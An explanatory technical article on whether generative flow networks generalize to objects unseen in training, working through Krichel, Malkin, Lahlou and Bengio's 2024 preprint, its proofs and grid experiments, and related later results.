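# Krichel, Malkin, Lahlou and Bengio on generalization in generative flow networks

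## What is a generative flow network, and what would it mean for one to generalize?

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds an object, such as a molecule or a graph, through a sequence of random steps. It learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a positive score called the reward. Researchers at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, introduced the method in 2021, and others have since applied it to drug-like molecules, antibodies, evolutionary trees and causal graphs. Most of these problems have so many possible objects that training covers only a tiny share of them. A GFlowNet generalizes if it also produces the remaining objects with the right probabilities.

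Anas Krichel, Nikolay Malkin, Salem Lahlou and Yoshua Bengio studied this problem in "On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks", a July 2024 preprint that combines a formal definition, proofs and experiments on small grids. Malkin has published as Esmeralda S. Whitammer since 2026. In *Papers and presentations*, Whitammer asks that citations keep the name printed on each paper, and still lists the 2024 paper as a preprint.

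### How the sampler works

A grid is the usual teaching example, and the primer in *GFlowState* (Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) uses one. The sampler starts in one corner. The network takes the current square as input and outputs a probability for each allowed action: move one square right, move one square up, or stop. The sampler draws an action at random from these probabilities, carries it out, and repeats this from each new square until it draws "stop". The square where it stops is the finished object, and its path is the trajectory. When the objects are molecules, the states are partly built molecules and an action attaches another building block.

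The network's table of next-step probabilities is the forward policy, P_F. Several trajectories may lead to the same object x, so the chance of ending at x is a sum over all of them:

P(x) = Σ over trajectories ending at x of ∏ P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁)

The network is trained to generate each object x with probability R(x)/Z, where R(x) is the reward of x and Z is the sum of the rewards of all objects. Z is usually unknown, because computing it would require scoring every object.

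The word "flow" comes from an analogy with water in pipes, which *Trajectory balance* (2022) spells out. An amount Z of water enters at the starting state, splits at every junction, and drains out at the finished objects. The state flow F(s) is the amount passing through state s. If inflow equals outflow at every junction and exactly R(x) drains out at each object x, then a sampler that chooses among the outgoing pipes in proportion to their flow ends at each object x with probability proportional to R(x).

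*A Theory of Continuous Generative Flow Networks* (Lahlou, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) describes GFlowNets as "amortized variational inference algorithms". "Inference" here often means Bayesian inference. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the data, and that product can serve as the reward. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, did this for causal graphs, where there are too many possible graphs to compute the posterior exactly. "Amortized" means that the network does a large amount of computation once, in training, so that generating each sample afterwards takes little.

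The older way to sample from such a distribution is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts from some object and repeatedly makes small random changes to it. Over a long enough run, the chain visits objects in proportion to their rewards. But when the high-reward objects sit in separate clusters, the chain must make many unlikely moves in a row to get from one cluster to another, so it may stay stuck for a very long time. A GFlowNet builds each sample from the starting state, so it doesn't have to travel between clusters. It must still learn that the other clusters exist, and Pan, Malkin and colleagues (2023) note in *Better Training of GFlowNets with Local Credit and Incomplete Trajectories* that this relies on exploration and on the ability of machine learning to generalize.

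GFlowNets also resemble reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from rewards. That agent usually aims to find the actions with the highest reward, and if it succeeds, it may produce the same best molecule every time. A GFlowNet should produce the second-best molecule nearly as often as the best if their rewards are nearly equal. Some versions of reinforcement learning add a bonus for randomness and come closer to this behavior, but without a correction they favor objects that many trajectories can reach. The worked example below shows the size of this error in a small case.

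### Three training losses

Training needs a loss, a number that is zero when the policy is right and that can be computed without knowing Z or summing over all trajectories. The three losses in the 2024 preprint all use a second policy, the backward policy P_B, which gives the probability of each previous step in taking an object apart. P_B divides an object's reward among the different paths that lead to it, and the sampler doesn't use it to build objects.

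Trajectory balance (TB) compares the two policies over a whole trajectory τ that ends at x:

L_TB(τ) = ( log [ Z · ∏ P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) ] − log [ R(x) · ∏ P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ) ] )²

The network learns the forward policy, a single number for Z and, unless the user fixes one, a backward policy. If this loss is zero on every complete trajectory, the sampler draws objects exactly in proportion to their rewards.

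Detailed balance (DB) makes the comparison one step at a time, for a move from s to s′:

L_DB(s, s′) = ( log [ F(s) · P_F(s′ | s) ] − log [ F(s′) · P_B(s | s′) ] )²

At a finished object, the true reward R(x) replaces F(x). With this loss, the network must learn a flow for every state, while with TB it learns only the total flow. According to *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021), such step-by-step losses need many updates to carry an error at the end of a long trajectory back to the early steps. TB corrects all the steps at once, though its gradients can be noisier on long trajectories. These differences in training speed don't show which loss extrapolates better.

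Forward-looking detailed balance (FL-DB), which Pan and colleagues introduced, keeps the DB loss and changes how the network represents the flow:

log F(s) = log R(s) + log F̃(s)

The network learns only F̃, the forward-looking factor. The formula supplies the reward already earned at s, so the network predicts only what the remaining steps will add. The formula therefore requires a reward for unfinished objects. Half a molecule may have a meaningful score, and a reward that sums separate terms can certainly be computed for an unfinished object, but many rewards are defined only for complete objects.

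### A grid with four squares

Suppose the sampler may stop on any square of a two-by-two grid. The starting square and the squares to its right and above it each have reward 1, and the far corner has reward 3. The total reward Z is therefore 6, and a correct sampler stops at the far corner half the time.

The backward policy is uniform, so it steps back from the far corner to either middle square with probability 1/2. Together with the rewards, this determines every flow. The far corner has flow 3, of which 1.5 comes through each middle square. Each middle square also has a reward of 1, so its flow is 2.5. The starting square has its own reward of 1, so its flow is 1 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 6, which is Z. Dividing the flow along each move by the flow of the square it leaves gives the forward policy.

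| Square | Reward | State flow | Chance of stopping, once there | Chance of ending there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Right | 1 | 2.5 | 2/5 | 1/6 |
| Above | 1 | 2.5 | 2/5 | 1/6 |
| Far corner | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

From the start, the sampler moves to each middle square with probability 2.5/6, or 5/12, and from there to the corner with probability 3/5. Each of the two routes to the corner has probability 5/12 × 3/5 = 1/4, so the sampler reaches the corner with probability 1/2. The TB loss on either route is zero because the forward side, 6 × 1/4, and the backward side, 3 × 1/2, both equal 1.5.

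Reinforcement learning with a plain randomness bonus would sample this grid's objects in the wrong proportions, because it makes the probability of each trajectory, rather than each object, proportional to the reward. Two trajectories lead to the corner, so its reward would count twice, as 6 out of a total of 9, and the sampler would end there two-thirds of the time.

Fixing the backward policy, here as uniform, leaves exactly one correct forward policy, which makes the example and any proof much easier to handle. If the network could learn P_B instead, it could send all of the corner's flow through the right-hand square, which would then carry 4 while the other carried 1, and it would still sample objects with the right probabilities.

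### Hiding the corner

Now suppose that training never uses a trajectory that reaches the far corner. The three remaining trajectories are to stop at once, to go right and stop, and to go up and stop, so the network is trained only on the three rewards of 1.

The TB loss is zero on all three trajectories if Z is 3 and the policy chooses each with probability 1/3, never going on to the corner. This implies a hidden reward of 0. But the correct policy from the table, with Z at 6 and a hidden reward of 3, also has zero loss on them. For instance, going right and stopping gives 6 × 5/12 × 2/5 = 1, which matches the reward.

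There is a solution for every hidden reward h ≥ 0, with Z = 3 + h and a flow of 1 + h/2 through each middle square. The corner then gets probability h/(3 + h), which is 1/4 for h = 1 and 99 percent for h = 297. DB also allows any such h, because without the steps into the corner it doesn't constrain how much flow a middle square carries beyond its own reward. More data of the same kind would not help, because the loss is already zero.

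The probability the network gives the corner depends on its own bias, which comes from its architecture, its starting weights and the path gradient descent takes from them. If training happened to leave the chance of stopping at each middle square at 1/2, the implied hidden reward would be 2 and the corner would get probability 2/5, for reasons unrelated to the corner itself. A network biased toward regular patterns might instead assign it a reward of 1, like the other squares, which is reasonable but wrong here. Extrapolation can only work where the reward has some regularity, and nothing in three equal rewards indicates a peak.

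This bias appears even when nothing is hidden. Whitammer and colleagues trained both policies on large grids and found that the sampler tended to take all its steps in one direction before turning. Other policies would have been equally correct, but this one stays nearly constant over much of the grid, which they suggested may make it easier for the network to represent precisely.

The bias is sometimes harmful. A network shares its weights across states, so what it learns at one state affects its output at others. This sharing makes generalization possible, but *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) describes states that a network cannot distinguish. In one example, a sampler must add one of two possible edges to a graph, and a common type of graph network gives both edges the same internal representation. The sampler then chooses each edge half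 the time, whatever the rewards are. Training on both finished graphs does not fix this, but letting the policy depend on earlier steps does.

### Why the unseen part dominates

Letting the sampler visit the corner would fix the small grid, but realistic problems have too many states to visit them all. The molecule task that Pan and colleagues used has about 10¹⁶ states, and the sampler chooses among 100 to 2,000 actions at each step. A training run that scored a billion different molecules would have covered one in ten million. Because the training policy can favor promising regions, a good run may find a much larger share of the total reward than of the molecules. But the total reward is unknown, and the network must still assign a probability to every molecule it has not tried.

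The proof that zero loss means correct sampling therefore provides little assurance by itself, because it assumes zero loss on every trajectory, and a real training run computes the loss on only a small fraction of them.

Atanackovic and Bengio (Emmanuel, not Yoshua) make the same point about unvisited states in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (2024). They used a space of 72,296 small graphs, few enough to compute every probability exactly, and in some experiments kept whole families of graphs out of training. They also used a looser definition of generalization, "not memorizing". The test is to train one network on the true rewards and another on the same rewards shuffled at random among the graphs. Shuffling removes any pattern, so the second network can only memorize. If the first learns its task more easily, it is presumably using structure in the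 rewards. This comparison can show that a network has found a pattern, but not whether the pattern continues into states it was not trained on.

### Definition 1

Krichel and colleagues gave a more formal answer, in the language of statistical learning theory. Their Definition 1 treats generalization as a bound on the expected loss over a test distribution, in terms of the training loss and the number of samples. With n training trajectories τ₁, …, τₙ and B standing for the bounding expression, it has this form:

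E_test[ L(τ) ] ≤ B( L_train, n ), where L_train = (1/n) · Σ L(τᵢ)

The left side is the average loss on trajectories from the test distribution. In ordinary supervised learning, B is often the training loss plus a term that shrinks as n grows, provided training and test examples come from the same distribution.

The definition only describes what a guarantee would look like, and the four-square grid shows why one is hard to prove. If the network implies a hidden reward of h when the true value is 3, the TB loss on a trajectory to the corner is (log(h/3))². That is 0 for h = 3, about 1.2 for h = 1 and about 21 for h = 0.03, and it grows without limit as h approaches 0. The training loss is zero in every case. So if the test distribution includes the corner, no finite bound that depends only on the training loss and n can hold for all these networks. A proof needs a further assumption about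 the network or about how the test trajectories relate to the training ones.

The choice of test distribution matters just as much. A natural choice is to test on-policy, with trajectories drawn from the sampler's current policy, but the expected loss can then be close to zero even when the sampler almost never reaches the corner and so misses half of the target distribution. As h approaches 0, the loss on a trajectory to the corner grows, but the chance of drawing such a trajectory shrinks faster, so the expected on-policy loss falls toward zero.

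## What do the proofs guarantee about objects never seen in training?

Krichel and colleagues proved three propositions about samplers trained with trajectory balance, none of which guarantees anything about an object that training has no chance of reaching. The first two bound the average loss on a test distribution, and the third concerns small changes in the reward. Each proposition relies on an assumption that does not hold in ordinary GFlowNet training, and researchers have since tried to weaken or replace these assumptions.

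### Proposition 1: independent trajectories

Proposition 1 assumes that the n training trajectories come independently from one fixed distribution π. It also assumes that the TB loss stays below some number M for every trajectory and every network of the chosen kind. Then, with probability at least 1 − η:

E_π[ L(τ) ] ≤ L_train + 2 · Rad + M · √( log(1/η) / 2n )

Rad is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well networks of this kind could fit pure noise. The last term allows for an unlucky draw of training trajectories. For M = 100 and 95 percent confidence, this term is about 1.2 with 10,000 trajectories and 0.12 with a million. This is a textbook bound for any bounded loss, and the proof just applies it to TB. Krichel and colleagues did not compute the complexity term, which can be large for a big neural network.

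Assuming that the loss is bounded by M excludes cases like the hidden corner of the four-square grid, where the loss grew without limit. Clipping the loss or mixing some uniform randomness into the policy would restore a bound.

The test trajectories, like the training trajectories, are drawn from π. The proposition still applies if π can reach the corner but the n training draws happen to miss it. But if π never reaches the corner, no test trajectory does either, and the left side can be zero whatever probability the network gives the corner.

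Krichel and colleagues call the independence assumption "unrealistic". A GFlowNet usually learns from trajectories that its current policy generates, often with added randomness, so every update changes the distribution of the next trajectories.

### Proposition 2: from the sampler's own loss to the target

The second proposition drops independence. Let P* be the trajectory distribution of a perfectly trained sampler, P_F that of the actual sampler, and ε the expected loss of the actual sampler on its own trajectories. If the loss lies between 0 and M and Z is known, then:

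E_P*[ L(τ) ] ≤ (M/√2) · ε^(1/4) + ε

The proof has three steps.

1. With the correct Z, the TB loss on a trajectory is the square of log(P_F(τ)/P*(τ)). The average of this logarithm over the sampler's own trajectories is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the KL divergence is at most √ε.
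2. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a bound on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. The distance is at most √(KL/2), and therefore at most ε^(1/4)/√2.
3. If a quantity lies between 0 and M, its averages under two distributions differ by at most M times their total variation distance. Applying this to the loss itself gives the result.

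The fourth root makes the bound very weak. A loss of 100 means the network gives a trajectory about 22,000 times too much or too little probability, which can easily happen for a neglected object. With M = 100 and an on-policy loss of 0.0001, the bound is about 7. At that on-policy loss, the sampler's own trajectories typically have probabilities within 1 percent of the right value. But the bound still allows typical errors of a factor of 14 on trajectories from the target. To bring the bound below 1, the on-policy loss must fall to about 0.00000004.

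The intermediate result in step 2 is more useful than the proposition. An on-policy loss of 0.0001 limits the total variation distance to about 0.07, so the probability of any group of objects, seen or unseen, can be too low by at most about 7 percentage points.

Even this requires the exact value of ε, which is an expectation over everything the sampler could generate, not the average over the trajectories used in training. The number of trajectories n does not appear in the bound. Someone could estimate ε with fresh trajectories from the finished sampler, but rare failures matter too much at this scale. A loss of 100 on just one trajectory in 2.5 billion would add 0.00000004 to ε.

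### Why Z must be known

Suppose a mode, meaning a group of similar high-reward objects, holds 10 percent of the target probability, but the sampler reaches it only once in a billion attempts and samples everything else in the right proportions. Each trajectory leading to an object outside the mode then has 1/0.9 times its proper probability.

Suppose a sampler misses a mode that holds a tenth of the total reward but samples all other objects in proportion to their reward. If Z has its true value, the loss on each trajectory it samples is (log(1/0.9))², or about 0.011, because the probabilities of the objects it visits are too high. The loss can therefore show, without a visit to the missing mode, that about a tenth of the total reward is missing, but it can't show where that reward is.

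But ordinary TB training learns Z from the same trajectories. Setting Z to 0.9 of its true value cancels the factor of 1/0.9 and brings the loss on these trajectories to zero, so gradient descent pushes Z toward the wrong value.

| | True Z | Z learned as 0.9 of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on trajectories outside the missed mode | 0.011 | 0 |
| Expected on-policy loss | 0.011 | 0.0000003 |
| Expected loss under the target distribution | 34 | 34 |

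With the learned Z, the inequality in Proposition 2 is false. The largest loss here is about 343, so the formula would give an upper limit of about 5.9, but the true expected loss under the target is 34. The result therefore depends on Z being known, which it isn't in most applications.

### Proposition 3: stability

The third proposition is about how much the sampler changes when the reward changes slightly. Krichel and colleagues call a GFlowNet β-stable if, for any two rewards that differ by less than d on every object, the probabilities that the two trained samplers give to every trajectory differ by less than βd.

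Proposition 3 establishes this for two rewards with the same total Z, a uniform backward policy and training that reaches a global minimum of the TB loss. Under these conditions, the probability of a trajectory τ that ends at x has a simple formula:

P(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ | x) / Z

If R(x) changes by at most d, P(τ) changes by at most (C/Z) · d, where C is the largest backward probability of any trajectory. On the four-square grid, C is 1 and Z is 6. Moving 0.1 of reward from the far corner to the starting square raises the probability of stopping immediately from 0.167 to 0.183. This increase of 0.1/6 is the maximum under the bound. The preprint also states that C/Z lies between 0 and 1, but this holds only if Z is at least as large as C. If the rewards add up to 0.5, C/Z could be 2.

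This argument uses a formula for the exact solution and doesn't involve the neural network. That solution depends on the rewards of all objects, including any that training leaves out. A trained network can behave quite differently. When the far corner was hidden, zero loss on the other rewards left the corner's probability undetermined.

The concept of stability comes from supervised learning, where an algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes its predictions. Bousquet and Elisseeff showed in 2002 that such stability implies a generalization bound. By analogy, Krichel and colleagues put the whole reward function in place of the training set. But their definition involves no sample of objects, so the older theorem does not apply, and they do not prove a new one showing that stability implies generalization.

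### Bounds with usable numbers

A bound is vacuous if it exceeds the largest possible error. Da Silva, Souza and colleagues gave the first non-vacuous bounds for GFlowNets in *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (ICLR 2025). They replaced the TB loss in the guarantee with flow consistency in subgraphs, an error measure that always lies between 0 and 1.

The measure takes a small random batch of objects and rescales their rewards and their learned probabilities so that each set sums to 1. It then computes the total variation distance between the two and averages this over many batches. Suppose a batch contains the start and the far corner of the four-square grid. Their true shares are 1/4 and 3/4. A network that implies a reward of 1 for the corner gives each a share of 1/2, so the error on this batch is 0.25. Z cancels in the rescaling, so the measure doesn't require it.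 Objects that never enter a batch cannot affect the result.

The bound uses the PAC-Bayes method, which gives guarantees for a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution. The extra term in the bound depends on how much this distribution differs from a prior, which is a distribution chosen without the data used to evaluate the bound. With a generic prior, the difference is usually large enough to make the bound vacuous. Da Silva and colleagues therefore used 60 percent of their 30,000 trajectories to learn a good prior and the other 12,000 to evaluate the bound. If the final distribution were identical to the prior, the extra term would be only about 0.02 at 95 percent confidence.

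Da Silva and colleagues obtained bounds below 1 on all four tasks they tried: building sets, building bags (sets with repeats), designing sequences, and generating short DNA strings scored by how strongly they bind to a human protein. This is evidence that the networks did more than memorize their training trajectories. But the trajectories were independent draws from a fixed distribution, as in Proposition 1, and the guarantee covers new draws from that distribution. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this setup differs from normal training, and compare it to a single round of normal training.

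They also derived bounds that no one can compute in practice but that show which features of a task make guarantees harder. One bounds the KL divergence between the target and the sampler, using independent trajectories from the target and a policy that always chooses uniformly at random with some probability α. Its penalty grows with this quantity:

(trajectory length) × log( (number of available actions) / α )

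For 100 actions and α = 0.01, this is about 92 for 10-step trajectories and 920 for 100-step ones. A second bound, for detailed balance, also gets looser as the maximum length grows. These results concern how tight a guarantee can be, so a network might still do well on long trajectories. They also assume training can sample trajectories of every length, so they don't cover a network trained only on short ones.

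### Failing with 90 percent of objects covered

The same paper contains a counterexample that is a larger version of the hidden corner. A sampler builds sets of 6 elements from a pool of 64. Each element has a score, and a set's reward is the exponential of the sum of its elements' scores. During training, the sampler essentially never adds element 1.

The sets without element 1 make up 58/64, or 90.6 percent, of all possible sets. Yet the sampler failed to learn the right distribution, while one that sometimes chose its actions at random succeeded. The sampler failed because the reward of every set containing element 1 includes a factor that depends on that element's score. This score cannot be inferred from the other 63, since da Silva and colleagues drew each score at random. A larger pool can bring the share of sets without element 1 as close to 100 percent as one likes, but the problem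 remains.

So the share of objects covered in training is a poor guide to generalization, which depends on whether those objects contain the information needed to infer the rest. If training had included a modest number of sets with element 1, a network that had learned the additive pattern could in principle have worked out the rewards of the others.

Da Silva and colleagues also gave an inequality that relates the sampler's error to its training loss, multiplied by a factor for how far the training distribution is from uniform. This distance, measured by the chi-squared divergence, was 456 for the restricted sampler and 1.24 for the one with random actions. The inequality is useful only for such comparisons because its proof drops a constant that includes half the number of objects, which is about 37 million for this task.

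### How training loss relates to distribution error

Several papers in 2026 re-examined what a small loss implies. *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) first shows that an almost perfect sampler can have a very large loss. In one example, a tree has 59,049 leaves, all with reward 1, and the sampler is correct except that it samples one leaf as if its reward were one millionth. The total variation distance is about 0.00002, but the loss on the trajectory to that leaf is 191.

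In the other direction, they proved that if the TB loss is at most c² on every trajectory, the total variation distance is at most 1 − exp(−2c). A loss of at most 0.0001 on every trajectory therefore limits the distance to 2 percent. The bound doesn't require knowing Z. With detailed balance, the errors of single steps can add up, so a loss of at most 0.0001 on each step only limits the distance to 63 percent for trajectories of 50 steps.

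Checking every trajectory is impossible in a large space, so Lei and colleagues also provide a test based on samples. It requires trajectories from the sampler and trajectories that lead to objects drawn from the target distribution. If 1,000 trajectories of each kind all have a loss of at most 0.0001, the distance is below 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. With 50 samples from the target, the probability that all of them miss the missed mode described above is only 0.5 percent. But someone who could already sample from the target would have little need for a GFlowNet. Without such samples, the test can use a collection of high-reward objects found in training, but it then certifies only their probabilities relative to one another. For an RNA design task, Lei and colleagues used 10,000 of about 268 million possible sequences.

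Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, an October preprint, replaced the requirement on every trajectory with an average loss and a measure of coverage. For TB, their main inequality is:

KL(P_F ‖ P*) + KL(P* ‖ P_F) ≤ c · √( K · E_train[ L(τ) ] )

Here P_F and P* are the learned and target distributions over finished objects. The number c, which is at most 2, is the total absolute difference between the two trajectory distributions. The coverage factor K is large if training rarely visits the trajectories on which these two distributions differ. Adding the KL divergences in both directions removes Z from the problem because an error in Z shifts the log ratio by the same amount on every trajectory, and this shift cancels in the sum.

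In the missed-mode example, on-policy training with the learned Z gives an average loss of 0.0000003, but K is about 500 million because training almost never visits the mode. The right side of the inequality is about 2.6, and the true sum of the divergences is about 1.9. If a tenth of the training trajectories had led to the mode, K would have been 5 and the average loss would have been 34, which would have made the problem obvious. In practice, nobody can calculate K without knowing where the sampler is wrong. Hu and colleagues also point out that good coverage does not by itself justify using the average loss on a finite sample in place of the expected loss.

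Hu and colleagues also study training itself, including the case Proposition 1 leaves out, where the sampling distribution changes with the policy. If coverage stays good and the distribution changes slowly enough, the expected loss after T steps falls in proportion to 1/T, toward a minimum set by what the network cannot represent. The sum of the divergences falls in proportion to 1/√T, so halving its reducible part takes about four times as many steps. Hu and colleagues say that these conditions still need checking for real neural networks. Yu's earlier theoretical study, *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025), also considered convergence and the effect of reward noise, but according to Hu and colleagues, it analyzed different losses from those used in practice, so its rates do not carry over directly.

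Good coverage may not be enough when a sampler can return to an earlier state. Brunswic (2026), in *Universality and Convergence of Generative Flows*, studied flow matching, the original GFlowNet loss, which compares the inflow and outflow at each state. Suppose a state has an inflow of 1 and an outflow of 2. Adding a circulation of 1,000 around a loop through that state changes them to 1,001 and 1,002. Their ratio is then almost 1 and the loss almost disappears, but the sampler still draws the same objects. Brunswic proved, with proofs checked in the Lean proof assistant, that common ratio-based versions of this loss cannot bound the sampling error on graphs with loops, while versions based on the difference between the flows can. The grids in the 2024 preprint have no loops, so this problem does not affect them.

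If an object is deliberately kept out of training and the sampler gets its probability wrong, the coverage factor K is infinite, so the inequality puts no limit on the error. So far, only experiments have tested whether networks still give such objects the right probability.

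## What happened when parts of the reward were hidden?

Krichel and colleagues tested generalization on two-dimensional grids. In one test, they hid about three-quarters of the squares at random and compared TB, DB and FL-DB. In another, they trained samplers only on short trajectories to see whether the learned distribution would extend correctly to longer ones. In the first test, DB did slightly better than TB, and FL-DB did best. But FL-DB's lead may come from a leak in the design, and DB's advantage has more than one possible explanation.

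### Hiding squares at random

The sampler starts at (0, 0) and follows the same rules as on the four-square grid. Each test grid has nine high-reward regions, and the reward is:

R(x) = 0.001 + (number of high-reward regions that contain x)

A square inside one region has a reward of 1.001, about a thousand times the reward of a square outside all of them.

Krichel and colleagues used five grid sizes. They hid 48 of 64 squares, 108 of 144, 170 of 225, 302 of 400 and 675 of 900, and averaged the results over seven random seeds. For comparison, they also trained with each loss on the full grid. Throughout training they measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learned distribution P and the target P*:

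D_JS(P, P*) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(P* ‖ M), where M = ½ · (P + P*)

This is 0 if the distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, if they do not overlap. The grids are small enough to compute it exactly, by starting with probability 1 on the first square and following the policy from square to square to find the chance of stopping on each one.

The results are plotted as curves over training. With squares hidden, DB generally came closer to the target than TB, an advantage described as marginal in the preprint's introduction. FL-DB consistently did best.

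Krichel and colleagues suggested that DB generalizes better because it learns a flow F(s) for every square, not just the total Z. Multiplying F(s) by the probability of stopping at s gives the reward that the network implies for that square. They did not explain why this would help with hidden squares, but one possibility is that flows are easier to extrapolate than rewards. The flow through a square combines rewards from all the squares still reachable from it, so it may change more gradually across the grid than the reward does. Krichel and colleagues asked for tests of their hypothesis in harder environments.

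The divergence is a single number for the whole grid, so it combines errors on hidden squares with errors on visible ones. If the hidden squares hold three-quarters of the target probability, a sampler that never stopped on them but sampled the visible squares in exact proportion to their rewards would score about 0.38. DB could beat TB by guessing the hidden rewards better or by fitting the visible ones better. The full-grid curves show how well each loss works when no rewards are hidden, but they can't be used to separate the two kinds of error in a run with hidden squares.

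Hiding squares at random also leaves many clues about the hidden rewards. On one of the larger grids, a high-reward region of nine squares would have about a 92 percent chance of keeping at least one square visible. The network would then mostly have to fill gaps between known rewards, which is easier than finding a region with no visible squares.

The test is stricter than ordinary training in one respect, though. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) points out that generalization during training also improves later training. A sampler that generalizes well to new objects tries the promising ones sooner and can then learn their true rewards. When squares are hidden, the sampler can't use their true rewards to correct its errors.

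### Could the sampler cross hidden squares?

The preprint describes in two different ways how parts of the reward were hidden. According to the main text, Krichel and colleagues computed no loss for any trajectory that contains a hidden square, but a figure caption states that they only prevented the sampler from stopping on such a square.

The first version would leave almost nothing to train on. A large grid has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ten-step paths from the start. If three-quarters of the squares are hidden, each path has a chance of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million, of avoiding all of them, so the expected number of fully visible ten-step paths is about 0.001. Each further step doubles the number of paths but divides the chance by four, which halves the expected number. Even if the starting square is visible, the expected number of usable paths of all lengths is only about two, including the one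 that stops immediately.

So the caption probably describes the actual experiment, although this is an inference. The preprint's formal setup also supports this reading. It allows a separate node for the finished object at each square, which a trajectory reaches only by stopping there. With such nodes, a path that crosses a hidden square without stopping does not "contain" the hidden object.

If this is right, the networks received hidden squares as inputs many times during training and learned how to move on from them, but not how often to stop there. The hidden rewards are still undetermined, as with the hidden corner of the four-square grid. But giving these squares the right probability is easier than doing so for a square the network has never processed.

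This reading also casts doubt on the result for FL-DB, which computes the flow through a square as R(s) · F̃(s), where F̃(s) is the learned factor. When a training trajectory crosses a hidden square, computing the loss requires R(s) for that square. *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (2026) gives a general definition of FL-DB that also includes an energy, a term related to the reward, for every step. Unless the code replaced the hidden rewards, FL-DB would have used them in training even though the experiment was supposed to hide them.

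This could help a great deal. At every visible square where the sampler stops, DB trains the network to satisfy

F(s) · P_F(stop | s) = R(s)

while FL-DB divides out the reward and leaves

F̃(s) · P_F(stop | s) = 1

To get a hidden square right, a DB network must infer whether the product should be 1.001 or 0.001. An FL-DB network only needs to keep the product at 1, as on every visible square, because the formula supplies the correct reward. Even with this leak, the network may fail to keep the product at 1 on hidden squares, where nothing enforces it.

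Krichel and colleagues point out that FL-DB has access to rewards at intermediate states, which are often unavailable in practice. If those states included the hidden squares, FL-DB's lead is weak evidence of generalization.

DB has no such access, so the leak cannot explain its advantage over TB. Besides better extrapolation of flows, the advantage could come from how each network reduces its loss. When the loss is too high on a trajectory that crosses a hidden square, a DB network can reduce it by changing that square's flow without changing the policy. A TB network has no separate flow for the square, so it must change the policy, Z or the backward policy. Changing the policy may shift the probability of stopping on the hidden square for reasons unrelated to its reward. DB might therefore do less damage at hidden squares without learning anything useful about their rewards. This explanation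 is also speculative, and the published curves fit either one.

### Training on short trajectories

According to the preprint's abstract, the experiments focus on length generalization, but the comparison of losses used randomly hidden squares, which can be near the start or far from it. The evidence on length is two maps of learned distributions, both from samplers that used DB, so it cannot show whether DB handles longer trajectories better than TB.

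On the first map, Krichel and colleagues did not let the sampler stop at any square more than 7 steps from the start. The sampler still placed the hidden high-reward regions correctly. On the second map, they set the limit at 12 steps, and the result was weaker, especially at squares with a coordinate of 14 or 15. They attributed this to the general difficulty of out-of-distribution generalization, to inputs unlike those in training.

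In the length test, the two descriptions of hiding are equivalent. Every move takes the sampler one step farther from the start, so a path that ends within the limit never went beyond it. This makes the test cleaner than the random one.

The two maps probably differ in more than trajectory length. A limit of 7 steps matches the diagonal of an 8-by-8 grid with coordinates from 0 to 7. If that was the grid, training covered 36 of its 64 squares and included every value of each coordinate. The square (6, 6) was hidden, for example, but training included squares with 6 as the first coordinate and others with 6 as the second. The network could combine familiar rows and columns, which would be enough to generalize if the high-reward regions followed a regular pattern.

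The coordinates in the second map suggest a 16-by-16 grid. With a limit of 12, training covered 91 of the 256 squares and never included a coordinate of 13, 14 or 15. At least one of these values appears in 87 of the 165 hidden squares. These values resemble element 1 in the set-building counterexample, because training contains no direct information about them. A model could generalize to them only through a pattern that continues from smaller coordinates.

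The result may also depend on how the coordinates are encoded. In their own grid experiments, Atanackovic and Bengio used a one-hot encoding, which gives every coordinate value its own input. With this encoding, the input for 14 would always be off during training, so the loss would never adjust the weights attached to it. Turning that input on would then add essentially random numbers to the network's calculation. If Krichel and colleagues used the same encoding, the poor result at 14 and 15 would be expected with any of the three losses. An encoding that represents 14 as a slightly larger number than 13 would at least allow the network to continue a trend learned from smaller coordinates.

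### Hiding whole families of graphs

Atanackovic and Bengio published the final version of their study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Their 72,296 graphs have up to seven nodes, each in one of two colors. They defined three rewards of increasing difficulty:

- **Counting** depends on the number of nodes of each color.
- **Neighbors** depends on how many nodes have an even number of neighbors of the opposite color.
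- **Cliques** depends on groups of four fully connected nodes in which at least three share a color.

To build a test set, Krichel et al. picked a random graph with at least six nodes and removed it together with every graph that the sampler could build from it. They repeated this until they had removed about 10 percent of all graphs, which took around 35 picks. Because everything built from a removed graph is also removed, no path to a training graph can pass through a hidden one, which avoids the ambiguity of the grid experiment. The setup also resembles drug discovery, where a sampler will never encounter most large molecular fragments during training.

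In the first set of experiments, Atanackovic and Bengio computed the exact flows and policies and trained networks to reproduce them. The networks also did well on the hidden graphs. Sometimes they came closer to the target distribution than a GFlowNet that could explore every graph. But the exact flow through a visible graph includes the rewards of hidden graphs that can be reached from it, so some information about the test set leaked into training. Atanackovic and Bengio allowed this because they wanted to know how hard the functions are to learn.

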